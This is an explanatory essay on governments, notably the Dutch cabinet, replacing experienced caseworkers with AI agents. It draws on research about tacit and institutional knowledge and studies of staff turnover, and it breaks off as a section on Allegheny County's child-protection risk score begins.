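# Replacing experienced civil servants with AI agents and the loss of undocumented institutional knowledge

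## Why governments want AI agents to do casework, and what could be lost

Casework is the part of government that makes decisions about individual people, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, how much tax a shopkeeper owes, or whether a builder gets a permit. Caseworkers handle claims, debts, permits and pay files, and the experienced ones know a good deal that no manual or database contains. Some governments now hope to give part of this work to AI agents and employ fewer people. These agents are systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. An office that brings in agents and cuts staff at the same time may lose what its long-serving staff knew, and may notice only when decisions start to go wrong.

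The Dutch government has perhaps the most ambitious plan of this sort. On 26 October 2026 it announced that it would cut an estimated 25,000 full-time jobs in central government over several years. It expects to save €900 million in 2027 and €3.5 billion a year from 2035, as Stan reported in *Dutch government jobs* (2026). The cut comes to 16% of the 160,000 officials whom Bloomberg counted at the end of 2025, or 15% of the 168,000 in EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026). It applies to ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy, where some departments could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). Police, defence and the courts are exempt. Two agencies that do casework on a very large scale, the tax office and the benefits agency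 UWV, are already under strain and unlikely to escape the cuts, as Darroch noted in *Van der Burg plans to use more AI so government can cut payroll* (2026).

It is still unclear how much of the saving the cabinet expects to come from AI. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary in charge, cited non-binding motions in which parliament called for 20% more government productivity through AI. Before his plan, in September 2025, the member of parliament Buijsse had already proposed asking the government to use AI for a smaller state (*Motie van het lid Buijsse*, 2025). The cabinet will publish its AI goals and savings plans in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, there is little detail beyond an example Van der Burg gave to EenVandaag, in which digital systems check many tax returns so that fewer people have to. That could mean an AI agent or the sort of software that tax offices have run for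 decades. Mohammed Mohandis, a member of parliament for the party PRO, compared the plan to an empty shell, as Dagblad010 reported in *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026).

The government's papers give more detail about its intentions than its methods. In the letter that announced the cut, the Dutch government's *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), Van der Burg promised a simpler, smarter and smaller state and a multi-year approach within six months. He had given more detail in June, in the Dutch government's *Modernisering van de overheid* (2026). The ambition for AI in that letter was modest. The government would study how AI could take over repetitive administrative work and free people for other tasks, and AI would help bring overhead posts in the core ministries down from 50% of staff towards 35%. Two other remarks in the June letter are more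 relevant to casework. Van der Burg wrote that simplification means not every group can have special treatment, and that a smaller system of checks means accepting more risk, including of irregular spending.

In *Reactie op adviezen deskundige overheid* (2026), a letter of 9 October, the Dutch cabinet wrote that a smaller government does not mean one with less of the necessary core knowledge, and that it would build up, keep and actually use expertise in how policy works in practice. *Deskundige overheid* (2025), a report by the government's scientific council, the WRR, had described officials' expertise as traditionally well developed but far from secure. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in February 2026, the minister acknowledged that an ageing workforce affects the civil service and said that the cabinet was setting its savings target partly with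 this in mind. Retirements make it easier to cut staff without dismissals, but they also tend to remove the longest-serving people first.

Other governments have chosen differently. *Can AI replace government jobs?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's civil service has grown by more than a third in a decade to over 500,000, and that the opposition Conservatives promise to reverse the growth while Reform UK promises to go further. The Treasury's £16 billion savings programme of October 2026 mentions AI in places but gives no figure for it. The United States has already lost far more staff, with about 300,000 federal employees leaving in 2025 after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency tried to reshape the workforce. France is giving all public employees an AI assistant, but its government has said that it will not accept an AI that replaces civil servants. In a ten-month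 trial, the assistant cut the time employees spent writing by about 12% and summarising by 16%.

### From the arrival of a file to the decision

A claim for unemployment benefit, for example, arrives as an online form, perhaps with a letter from the former employer. The caseworker checks the claimant's identity and looks for missing papers, then looks for differences between the form and what other offices hold about the claimant, such as wage records at the tax office. This comparison is called data matching. Any difference still has to be explained, because the claimant may have hidden income or the employer may have entered a holiday payment under the wrong month.

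The caseworker phones or writes with questions, weighs the answers and settles on the facts, then applies the law. Some rules leave no choice, such as one that sets a fixed number of weeks of benefit. Others give the caseworker discretion, which is a choice among lawful ways of handling a case, such as whether to accept a late form or whether to collect a debt at once or over two years. Finally, the caseworker writes a decision with reasons, tells the claimant how to appeal, and releases or refuses the payment.

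Occasionally, following the written procedure exactly gives a wrong or unlawful result. Such cases are exceptions, and someone has to recognise them before they can be handled properly, though the file may contain nothing that marks them as unusual. A caseworker who recognises an exception can look for another lawful route or take the file to a colleague. An AI agent's equivalent of going to a colleague is escalation, which means passing the case to a person instead of deciding it.

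The software that governments bought in the 2010s could do little of this. Programmers wrote the rules in advance, and the program applied them to the fields of a database. It was fast and treated identical entries identically, but it could not read the employer's letter. If the programmers left something out, the program made the same mistake in every file of that type. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS sent mistaken demands to hundreds of thousands of people after officials had removed the staff who checked them.

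Given the same claim, an AI agent can read the letter, look up the wage records, draft a question to the employer, take in the reply and write the decision. No programmer has to foresee the misplaced holiday payment, because the underlying model has learned from a vast amount of text and may well recognise it. This is a real advance, and old complaints about rigid software don't automatically apply. But when information is missing, an agent can fill the gap with a plausible assumption and give fluent reasons for the result. A wrong decision of this kind is harder to spot than a nonsensical number on a bill. A model trained on text is also likely to be weakest on the facts about an office that nobody wrote down.

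### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Undocumented knowledge is what staff know but nobody has written down, whether or not it could be. It includes tacit knowledge, which a person uses in practice but cannot fully put into words. Institutional knowledge is a wider term for all the knowledge of an office's rules, data, history and people that is held in its staff, files and habits. Much of it is written down. The problem is the part that isn't, and philosophers and sociologists have given three useful accounts of that part.

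Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how, because they attend to the whole and rely on the details without noticing them. Similarly, a caseworker who has seen thousands of medical certificates might set one aside because it looks wrong. If a software designer asked her to list the signs of a false certificate, the list would be short, and a system built from it would miss certificates she would have caught. But how much people can tell depends on how they are asked. Polanyi noted that police kits for assembling a face from parts allow witnesses to communicate much of what they could not describe. In the same way, if the caseworker saw the suspect certificate beside twenty genuine ones, she may well point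 to the spacing of the stamp. Elicitation is the use of structured interviews or observation like this to bring out what experts know but have not written down.

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) distinguishes knowing that a rule holds from knowing how to apply it well. Ryle argued that skill cannot consist in consulting a rule before acting, because consulting a rule can itself be done well or badly and would therefore require another rule, and so on without end. Suppose a benefits manual allows officials to waive a debt in cases of "serious hardship". A trainee can recite the clause on the first day but will take longer to learn which applicants it fits. Further guidance would not remove the need for this skill, because officials would have to apply that guidance too.

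Philosophers still dispute the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, grasped in a practical way. The dispute matters little to an office, because on either view reading the manual is not enough. Ryle's regress is a strong argument against trying to put everything into rules, which was the method of the 2010s, but it does not show that machines cannot have skill. It is a weaker argument against a system that learns from worked examples, provided that examples of good decisions exist and show what the caseworker actually responded to.

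*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), by the sociologist Harry Collins, separates knowledge that people could put into words but haven't from knowledge that is hard to put into words. The distinction is useful for planning a handover because an office can collect much of the first kind by asking. People may not have shared it because they are keeping a secret, they assume everybody knows, or nobody has asked. For example, a caseworker may know that one large employer always reports its December bonuses in January, so the data match flags hundreds of honest claimants each winter. She could explain this in two lines, and an agent could use it from the first day. If nobody asks her before she retires, the agent will receive the same false flags with no record of what causes them.

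Collins describes two kinds of knowledge that are hard to put into words. One is physical, such as how to balance on a bicycle, and he did not think it was necessarily beyond machines. The other belongs to a community, and people acquire and maintain it by taking part in that community's life. An office example would be the sense of what counts as a reasonable search for work in a town whose main factory has just closed. Caseworkers, their managers, appeal judges and claimants' advisers adjust that standard month by month as they deal with one another. An exit interview can record the standard only as it was that day, so an AI agent working from the record will increasingly depart from current practice unless people keep correcting it. Collins argued that machines fail at this kind of knowledge because they do not take part in social life. He wrote that before large language models existed,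 and people dispute how far training on a society's text can substitute for belonging to it.

These kinds of knowledge need different remedies. Asking staff in time can save what they know about the December bonus. Knowledge about the certificate takes patient questioning to draw out, and the standard for job searches depends on people who stay in contact with the work. An office can look for its own gaps through shadow running, in which staff and the new system decide the same real cases, only the staff's decisions take effect, and the office compares the results. This works only while the office still has experienced staff.

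### The case for replacement

Many claimants have never had a wise, unhurried caseworker, and wait in a queue for an official whose post may be vacant. Joop's *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid*, an article opposing the cuts on a Dutch broadcaster's opinion site, describes a tax office with too few people to collect everything it should and long waits at UWV for the reassessment of disability benefits. Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public service quoted by EenVandaag, sees shortages throughout the agencies that carry out policy. Both present the shortages as a reason not to cut, but they are just as much a reason to automate. If experienced people are going to retire anyway and offices cannot fill the posts they have, the knowledge will be lost with or without AI, and a competent agent may be better than an empty post.

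Cost is the second pressure. Dutch central government staff grew by 41% between 2018 and 2025, and Van der Burg wrote in his June letter that people and businesses had not seen a matching improvement in results. Earlier cabinets also promised cuts, but staff numbers rose from about 139,000 in 2021 to 168,000 in 2025, according to Dagblad010. But the Netherlands has 70.9 public employees per thousand inhabitants, compared with a European Union average of 94, so the state is not obviously overstaffed. Estimates of what AI could save are less reliable. The Tony Blair Institute claimed in 2024 that AI could partly automate over 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time, but critics attacked the report for using AI in its own analysis.

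Governments also face rising demand for casework, and AI is itself adding to it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) screened 2,288 candidate services and identified 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which a surge in the number or complexity of requests strained a public service and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the surge to AI. In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to produce legal-sounding text with little effort, then submitted it by hand. Some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI, and some letters from German claimants ran to more than 4,000 pages.

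The study can't show how much of any surge AI caused, as Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the volumes they plot began rising before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They also judge the effects so far to be moderate. Still, government officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and it would be odd if so many had independently made the same mistake. The staffing problem created by such surges is probably the best argument that advocates of agents have. A government can introduce fees or in-person appointments quickly, but these deter poor and vulnerable people most. It can hire, if it has the money and can find the people. Or it can let agents handle routine files and keep services accessible to everyone. In 21 of the cases, governments had already responded with AI tools, nearly always for only one step of the process. Handing over whole cases on a large scale has no precedent,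 as the three researchers note.

They nevertheless think that agents are likely to suit government work, because bureaucratic rules and processes are generally well documented and exhaustive. They also cite benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems, on which agents are getting better at work resembling that of government. Most of the disagreement about replacement is over whether the documentation is as complete as they think. If it is, a departing caseworker takes away little that an agent couldn't read. But even a complete rulebook can leave open what happened in a particular claimant's case, whether the wage record is right, and which of two lawful courses to take. For example, the manual doesn't mention the employer with the late bonuses, who breaks none of its rules.

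As a partial answer, the Dutch cabinet wants to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year. With fewer special provisions, there would be less for anyone to know. Van der Meer doubts this will happen, because politicians keep having new ambitions that need new rules. Simpler law also would not correct a wrong wage record. In the debate that Dagblad010 covered in *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026), members of several parties welcomed AI as a way to lighten officials' workload, two of them provided that people did not lose contact with the government. Van der Burg has conceded that efficiency will not make up for all the cuts and that the state will have to stop doing some things.

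The timetable is also a problem. The cabinet wants to save €900 million in 2027, but it will publish its goals for AI only in the first quarter of that year. Some of the savings can come from shared desks, surplus buildings and fewer advisory councils, which are all in the plan. If some also come from caseworkers' salaries, those caseworkers will leave before anyone has shown that an agent can do their work, and quite possibly before anyone has asked them what they know about matters such as the December bonuses.

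## What experienced caseworkers know that the files do not say

Research on welfare offices suggests that experienced caseworkers have about six kinds of unwritten knowledge. They know what a database entry really means and how it goes wrong, which exceptions turn up and how to spot them, and how to get round a rule or a program that doesn't fit. They also know whom to call, how to read a claimant's account or silence, and why a rule exists. These kinds overlap, and a single case can call for all of them.

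### Why a longer manual would not be enough

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan expect AI agents to suit government work because its rules are thoroughly documented. The political scientist Michael Lipsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the abundance of rules in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). His street-level bureaucrats are the welfare workers, police officers, teachers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over what people get. In most public welfare departments, he wrote, the regulations were encyclopedic and changed constantly, so nobody could expect staff to follow more than the basic eligibility rules. Police officers, likewise, could not make an arrest for every offence they saw. Staff therefore choose which rules to apply, and Lipsky argued that their choices and routines effectively become the policy.

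An agent can search far more rules than a person can remember, which weakens part of this argument. It helps less when two rules conflict and only office habit determines which one applies. Lipsky also thought that governments could not simply abolish discretion, because some situations are too complicated for a set format and others call for compassion. He added that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker. That could preserve discretion even where it did no good.

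In a work-to-rule strike, employees stay at their posts but follow every regulation to the letter and do nothing outside their job descriptions, and the work slows to a crawl. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes such a strike at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, where workers dropped the quicker procedures they had devised and went back to the engineers' official ones, knowing this would slow the work and lower its quality. A later book by Scott, quoted on the economics blog EconLog, describes Paris taxi drivers bringing traffic to a standstill by obeying the whole highway code. Scott concludes that formal order always depends on informal practices that it does not recognise and cannot create by itself.

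A work-to-rule strike probably exaggerates how much the work depends on informal practices. Strikers want the work to stop and can choose the most obstructive reading of each rule, so an agent that followed the manual in good faith would do better. A strike also does not show which informal practices were useful. Scott himself warned that practical knowledge is often inseparable from domination, monopoly and exclusion.

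His comparison with harbour pilots is more useful to an office planning a handover. A ship's captain knows how to navigate, but near a major port he gives control to a pilot who knows its sandbars, currents and traffic. Much of what the pilot knows would be irrelevant in another port. A language model, with its general training in benefit law and payroll practice, is more like the captain.

### Six kinds of knowledge in real offices

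Software often has little to go on besides data fields. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, studied a large municipal job centre near Copenhagen that wanted to use AI to predict long-term unemployment. They observed and interviewed seven caseworkers during four weeks of visits spread over seven months in 2018 and 2019. The claimants they followed belonged to one of two legal groups, "2.2" for people who could take a full-time job within three months and "2.3" for people who had other problems to deal with first.

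A claimant coded 2.2 was sometimes someone whose medical evidence had not arrived. Caseworkers needed documents to put anyone in 2.3, and doctors' records could take longer to arrive than the caseworkers could wait. Management also restricted moves into 2.3, and one caseworker said a claimant had to be almost dead to get there. Staff therefore treated the code mainly as a statement of a person's rights and duties. A system that treated the code as a measure of fitness for work would count missing paperwork as good health. The developers building the prediction model had a related problem. They needed to know whether a case had ended with a job, but the most common recorded reasons for leaving a group were "other" and "change to other match group".

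To spot an exception, a caseworker has to know what an ordinary case looks like. One of the Danish caseworkers had a man in group 2.2 who had not worked for eight years, and concluded from that alone that something was wrong and that documents must be missing. The caseworker still could not move him without the papers. The staff called people waiting for such documents the "coming 2.3s", a category that did not exist in the official system.

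During the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department, which handles unemployment claims, tried to catch fraud by requiring a claimant's name, date of birth and Social Security number to match other government records exactly. *Born Under Punchcards*, The Connector's review of *Recoding America* (2023), reports that honest people failed this check because they did not know exactly how Social Security had recorded their names, while criminals with stolen records passed. Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote the book, founded the civic technology group Code for America and co-led the state's task force on the claims backlog, according to KQED's *Inside California's Billion-Dollar Bet to Overhaul Its Embattled Unemployment System*. The review credits the task force with discovering the problem, so the claims staff may not have known about it. People who work only on flagged files would have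 had little chance to see the fraudulent claims that were never flagged.

Of the kinds of undocumented knowledge, Pahlka describes workarounds most fully. The EDD's main database ran on a mainframe programmed in COBOL, a language from 1959. Staff had written keyboard shortcuts to get information out of it, and over the decades these became several rows of coloured buttons on claims processors' screens. Pahlka wrote that reading the 800-page training manual did not equip anyone to do the job, because much of the knowledge consisted of workarounds that employees passed to one another and that only some teams knew.

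In the Danish study, a caseworker worked around a rule that claimants in group 2.2 had to apply for at least two jobs a week or temporarily lose their benefit. One claimant, whom Petersen and colleagues call Lene, found it hard even to get up in the morning, so the caseworker told her to apply for two jobs over two weeks. The caseworker knew the law did not allow this, but expected a sanction to push her over the edge and achieve nothing. The decision was humane, but it meant that a claimant with a stricter caseworker could lose money for the same conduct. An AI agent that learned only the official rule would sanction Lene. If it also learned the workaround, it would need some way to tell which other claimants should have it.

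Caseworkers who don't know an answer can call someone who does. When a Danish caseworker took over a file, the computer system listed the claimant's previous caseworkers, so there was usually someone to ask. Colleagues also knew who was good with claimants who had an addiction or a history of violence. Most of the contacts the researchers recorded were within the job centre, but the work also depended on outsiders, such as the doctors whose records decided a claimant's group. Lene's caseworker also knew when not to call, and did not involve the team that handled sanctions. An office could easily give an agent a directory, but the list of previous caseworkers is not much use if agents have replaced the people on it.

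Caseworkers learn much of what they know about a claimant by meeting them. The Danish caseworkers told one another that a man smelled of alcohol, or that a woman got upset when the conversation turned to her health. A missed medical appointment can also be informative. The claimant may be refusing to cooperate, or may be too ill to attend the appointment that would have proved they were ill. In *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), one practitioner worried that "something might be lost" if a decision rested only on what somebody had written down.

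Bernardo Zacka's *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) reports a second ethnography, from an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. Zacka spent eight months there and worked as a receptionist, according to a review by Alex Sager. He describes the informal taxonomies that staff use when the rules don't settle a case, which suggests that private categories were not unique to the Danish office. He wrote on the book site Rorotoko that front-line work is less simple, repetitive and rule-bound than outsiders believe.

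Some offices do write part of this knowledge down. Child-welfare agencies, for example, train caseworkers to write detailed narratives about families. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) used computational text analysis of such notes from an agency in the American Midwest to find patterns of discretionary work that are otherwise hard to see. How much an office stands to lose therefore depends partly on whether it keeps full narratives or only codes and dates.

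Rules are often so old that nobody remembers the reasons for them. American unemployment insurance dates from the Social Security Act of 1935. Federal and state authorities have added to it for almost nine decades without simplifying it, Pahlka said in an interview for PBS's *Want to Fix the Government?* (2023). In Fortune (2025), she said that New Jersey's active rules come to 7,119 pages and that things in government are usually the way they are for a reason. California's request for bids to replace its unemployment system contained roughly 6,700 requirements, and a newcomer would struggle to tell which of them still served a purpose.

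Pahlka told PBS about Yadira Sanchez, an official who worked on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The law required Sanchez to produce extracts of drug data for health-care organisations. Each extract would have taken nine months to prepare and shown the data at only one moment. Sanchez understood that the purpose was to help the organisations improve care, so she gave them a secure live connection to the data, which was faster and, in the long run, cheaper. This departed from the letter of her instructions, and Pahlka agreed with the interviewer that such boldness can get an official into trouble.

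Such layers help explain Pahlka's best-known story. In the summer of 2020, her colleague Marina was questioning an EDD claims processor who kept apologising for not being sure of the answers, because he was "the new guy". She finally asked how long he had worked there, and he said 17 years. He explained that the people who really understood the process had been there for 25 years or more. Pahlka heard the story from Marina and retold it to the think tank ITIF (2023). It is a single anecdote, and nobody tested what the man knew, but what happened when the EDD hired thousands of beginners suggests that he was not just being modest.

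### Why it stays unwritten

On the governor's orders, the EDD hired 5,000 people within a few months. According to Pahlka, each new employee made the wait longer. Only very experienced processors could resolve the difficult claims, and many of them now had to train the newcomers, who sent each of them hundreds of requests for help. The backlog reached 1.2 million claims. Unemployment had also surged, so the backlog might well have grown anyway, but her explanation is consistent with the manual leaving out much of the job. The processors who could have written down the workarounds had the least time to do it, because they were answering the same questions one by one.

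More time would not have fully solved the problem, because experts no longer notice much of what they do, which was Polanyi's point about recognising faces. Researchers on surgical training have measured how much experts leave out as a result. They use cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks about the decisions involved.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three experts taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which a doctor opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the experts teaching it at the University of Southern California in 2010 and later interviewed them about it. They also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 items: 14 points of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and five decisions. In their teaching, the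 experts left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

The interviews recovered part of what was missing. When the experts recalled the procedure without prompting, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps, or 44%. Skilled questioning raised this to 31 steps, or 66%, which still left out a third of the procedure.

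These numbers are small, and the figure for decisions is based on only three people and five steps. Opening an airway is also a brief, physical task. Casework involves more talking and writing, so caseworkers may be more used to putting their reasons into words. But the reference list came from interviews with surgeons and would lack any step they all overlooked, so the surgeons may have omitted more than the figures suggest. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) cites research from a variety of fields in which experts often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions. If caseworkers are like the surgeons, a handover note one of them writes alone in her last week will leave out most of the decisions.

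Caseworkers' decisions can reveal some of what they don't mention. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) uses machine learning to look for short rules behind caseworkers' decisions about homeless households. This method depends on records of the facts the caseworkers responded to, and the Danish study gives good reason to doubt that offices always record them.

Some knowledge stays out of the record because it concerns practices that the rules forbid. Lene's caseworker could hardly have entered the arrangement in her file, since it broke the rule on job applications. Lipsky saw the same thing in many public services, where staff develop ways of coping that break the agency's policy but are essential to its survival. In his example, police policy forbids brutality, but supervisors may think they have to overlook some of it if officers are to risk assault. If an employer asks staff to write down everything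 they do, some of them would have to admit breaking rules, so it can expect incomplete answers unless it first promises not to punish them.

The Danish caseworkers also kept things out of the files that broke no rule. Among themselves they divided claimants into "light" and "heavy" 2.2s and 2.3s, according to how far they seemed from a job, and they used these categories to make decisions. One caseworker who ran a job skills course invited only "the best 2.3s", because they were the most likely to move up a group. Staff passed the categories on by word of mouth, which kept them in use even though caseworkers often left. They would never write them down, because claimants have a right to read their files and would not want to see themselves described as heavy. They also feared that a written label would stick after the person had changed, which they had often seen happen.

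Petersen and colleagues stress that these categories could be documented. Caseworkers refused to do so for moral reasons, and because they thought the words would mislead anyone outside the team. Their refusal differs from the surgeons' difficulty, and better interviewing would not necessarily overcome it. The study covered only seven caseworkers in one office, and they all knew the research was meant to inform an AI system, which may have made them more guarded. Their objection is still reasonable, because a department that put "heavy" into a database would have recorded the word without the conversation that gave it meaning, and would have wronged claimants in a way the caseworkers had taken care to avoid.

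### An invented case: the hotel cook

The following case is invented, including the manual. Marta cooks at a seaside hotel from May to September and earns €15,000. The hotel closes for the winter, and she claims unemployment benefit from 1 October. Each January the hotel reports the past year's wages to the tax office. Its payroll clerk always enters 1 January to 31 December as every employee's period of employment, because the software fills in those dates and nobody has ever objected.

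In February, a data match flags Marta's claim. Her file contains a benefit claim with no earnings after September, a wage record showing her employed until the end of December, and an unanswered letter from the benefits office. She has told the truth throughout, and the mistake is in the hotel's record, which has the correct total but the wrong dates.

The manual requires a caseworker who finds such an overlap to write to the claimant and allow 21 days for payslips. If none arrive, the caseworker treats the claimant as having worked for the whole period, spreads the year's pay evenly across it, and reclaims the benefit. In Marta's case, this calculation gives her €1,250 a month that she never earned that winter. A trainee who follows these instructions sends Marta a demand for money, and a supervisor who checks the file against the manual finds that the trainee followed every step correctly.

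An experienced caseworker recognises the hotel's name. She has seen this flag on its staff every February, and she knows the hotel is shut in December. She opens Marta's file for the previous year and finds the same flag, which a colleague closed. Then she sees that the unanswered letter was addressed to the hotel's staff lodgings, which have been empty since the autumn, so Marta has probably never seen the letter.

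Nobody answers the phone at the hotel in winter, so she rings its accountant in the next town and asks for the payslips. She could close the flag from memory, but she remembers why the manual is so strict. Some years ago a local builder kept his men at work while they drew benefit, and they all claimed to have lost their payslips. The hotel might also have kept a cook on into October to clear out the kitchen, in which case Marta would owe part of a month's benefit. The payslips arrive by email that afternoon, and the last one is for September.

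An AI agent that could search old files and send an email could take every one of these steps. But nothing in Marta's file shows that the hotel's dates reflect a habit of its payroll clerk, and under the manual her silence is enough to settle the matter. The veteran closes the case with a short entry: employment ended 30 September, confirmed by employer, no overpayment. The entry is accurate and would satisfy an auditor. It doesn't mention the clerk, the accountant or the empty lodgings, so whoever opens the next file from the hotel will start with the same wrong dates.

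## What staff experience is worth, and where it misleads

The caseworker who phoned the hotel's accountant saved Marta from a debt she did not owe. A department deciding how many such caseworkers to keep would want to know what their experience is worth on average. Managers tend to give veterans the harder cases, so simply comparing them with beginners would give the wrong answer. The best studies therefore use offices where cases reach staff almost at random.

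### What two years in the job are worth

Many Swedish job centres used to assign jobseekers to caseworkers by date of birth. One caseworker might take everybody born between the 1st and the 5th of a month, and a colleague everybody born between the 6th and the 10th. *What makes a good caseworker?* (Cederlöf, Söderström and Vikström, 2021) uses this rule to compare 6,812 caseworkers over 2.2 million unemployment spells that began between 2003 and 2010. Offices sometimes made exceptions, so the comparison uses the caseworker each person should have had under the rule.

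Jobseekers whose caseworker had at least two years' experience spent about 2.8% less time unemployed than those with a newer one, and were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to leave unemployment within 180 days. Further experience added nothing, although more than half of the caseworkers had ten years or more. The gain does not seem to come from weak beginners leaving, since the better beginners were, if anything, more likely to leave. Caseworkers' education made no difference, nor did male caseworkers' scores on the army's ability tests. But unemployment was 3.2% shorter when the caseworker had previously worked in an industry similar to the jobseeker's, perhaps because they understood the trade or still knew people in it.

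These results are some evidence against the claim, made about California's unemployment agency, that an office depends on its 25-year veterans. But helping somebody find a job is a different task from deciding whether a wage record is right. Cederlöf and colleagues measured time out of work, which would not show whether a caseworker had stopped a false demand for money. Averages also hide rare cases. If a hotel's payroll error affects thirty claimants in a district of many thousands, the one person who knows about it will barely change the district's figures.

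Caseworkers differ from one another in ways that length of service does not explain. *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?* (Ziegler, 2025) covers about 560 caseworkers in Austrian offices that assign clients by month of birth. A caseworker one standard deviation above average (better than roughly five in six colleagues) gave clients six more days of employment in the first year and about 2% higher earnings. Ziegler also cites Amelie Schiprowski's study of unplanned absences among Swiss caseworkers, which found that meetings with half of them had no effect on job finding. An early draft of that study, *The Role of Caseworkers in Unemployment Insurance* (Schiprowski, 2017), also found that a missed meeting did more harm when the absent caseworker had served longer. Other economists' summaries of the later version mention only how productive the caseworker was, so the result on length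 of service deserves little weight.

Officials who buy goods for the state vary too. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, analysed 16 million public purchases in Russia and compared the prices that different buyers paid for the same narrowly defined items. Individual officials and their organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in price, and those who paid less also spent better by other measures. Because this figure includes the effect of the organisation, and a good buyer may owe more to talent than to practice, it is closer to an upper limit on what experience could explain than to an estimate of it. Best and colleagues also found that a rule favouring domestic suppliers improved purchasing considerably, but only where ineffective officials applied it, so a written rule can apparently make up for a weak official.

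### When offices replace their staff or close

Elections in Brazil provide the best evidence on what happens when many public employees leave at once. When a new party wins the mayor's office, it replaces municipal staff well below the top. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost with those where it narrowly won. Because these elections were close, the two groups should otherwise be similar. After a change of party, test scores in schools run by the municipality were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. There was no such effect in other local schools, where the mayor does not control appointments.

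In a companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco found that the municipal workforce grew after a change of party and that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher, so the harm did not come from a shortage of people. This comes closer than any of the other turnover or closure studies to separating the effect of what staff know from the effect of how many there are. It still doesn't isolate knowledge, because a mayor's appointees may be less able than the people they replace, and any upheaval distracts those who stay. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) noted in slides on the same work that turnover could also help by removing entrenched staff, but the losses evidently outweighed that benefit in these schools.

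The effect is modest. For comparison, Cederlöf and colleagues cite estimates that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises scores by 0.10 to 0.30 standard deviations. The effect seems real, since Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation. Outgoing politicians, like incoming mayors, can cause such disruption. Toral (2024) argues in *Turnover* that politicians who have lost an election reshuffle staff before they leave, and that services suffer.

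Studies of office closures are closer to casework but provide less evidence about staff knowledge. Social Security field offices in the United States help people apply for disability benefits, while examiners elsewhere make the medical decision. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) compared areas affected by 118 closures since 2000 with areas that would lose their office more than two years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%, so the closures must have deterred many who would have qualified. The effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

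But the agency generally offered staff a move to another office in the region, so it probably kept much of what they knew. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at neighbouring offices and 4% to longer drives. The remaining 42% covers all the other difficulties applicants faced in changing offices. The loss of a clerk who knew the local doctors and employers could be part of that, but the study doesn't measure it separately.

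Closures elsewhere had mixed effects:

- In British Columbia, where the number of offices fell from 128 to 64, each closure cut the local welfare caseload by an average of 11.5%, according to Hicks (2025), in *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-up and Targeting*. The drop in disability cases was 1.6% and not statistically significant.
- In one American state, participation in food assistance fell by 7% to 9% over the two years after a closure, as Bitler, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersection of Place and Need*, found.
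- In Israel, the opening and closing of offices had no significant effect on take-up of the five largest social security programmes, according to *The unexpected impact of geographic access on take up of social benefits*.

Enrolment also fell in Indiana when the state moved caseworkers' help to call centres and websites. All these studies measure the effect of losing nearby help with applications. An AI agent that guided applicants through the forms might reverse much of that effect using only what is in the manual.

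### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe directly how experienced staff act as a check on a machine. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers listen to the report, look up the family in the county's records and decide whether to "screen in" the case, that is, send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of pieces of data in a risk score from 1 to 20. The score predicts whether the authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

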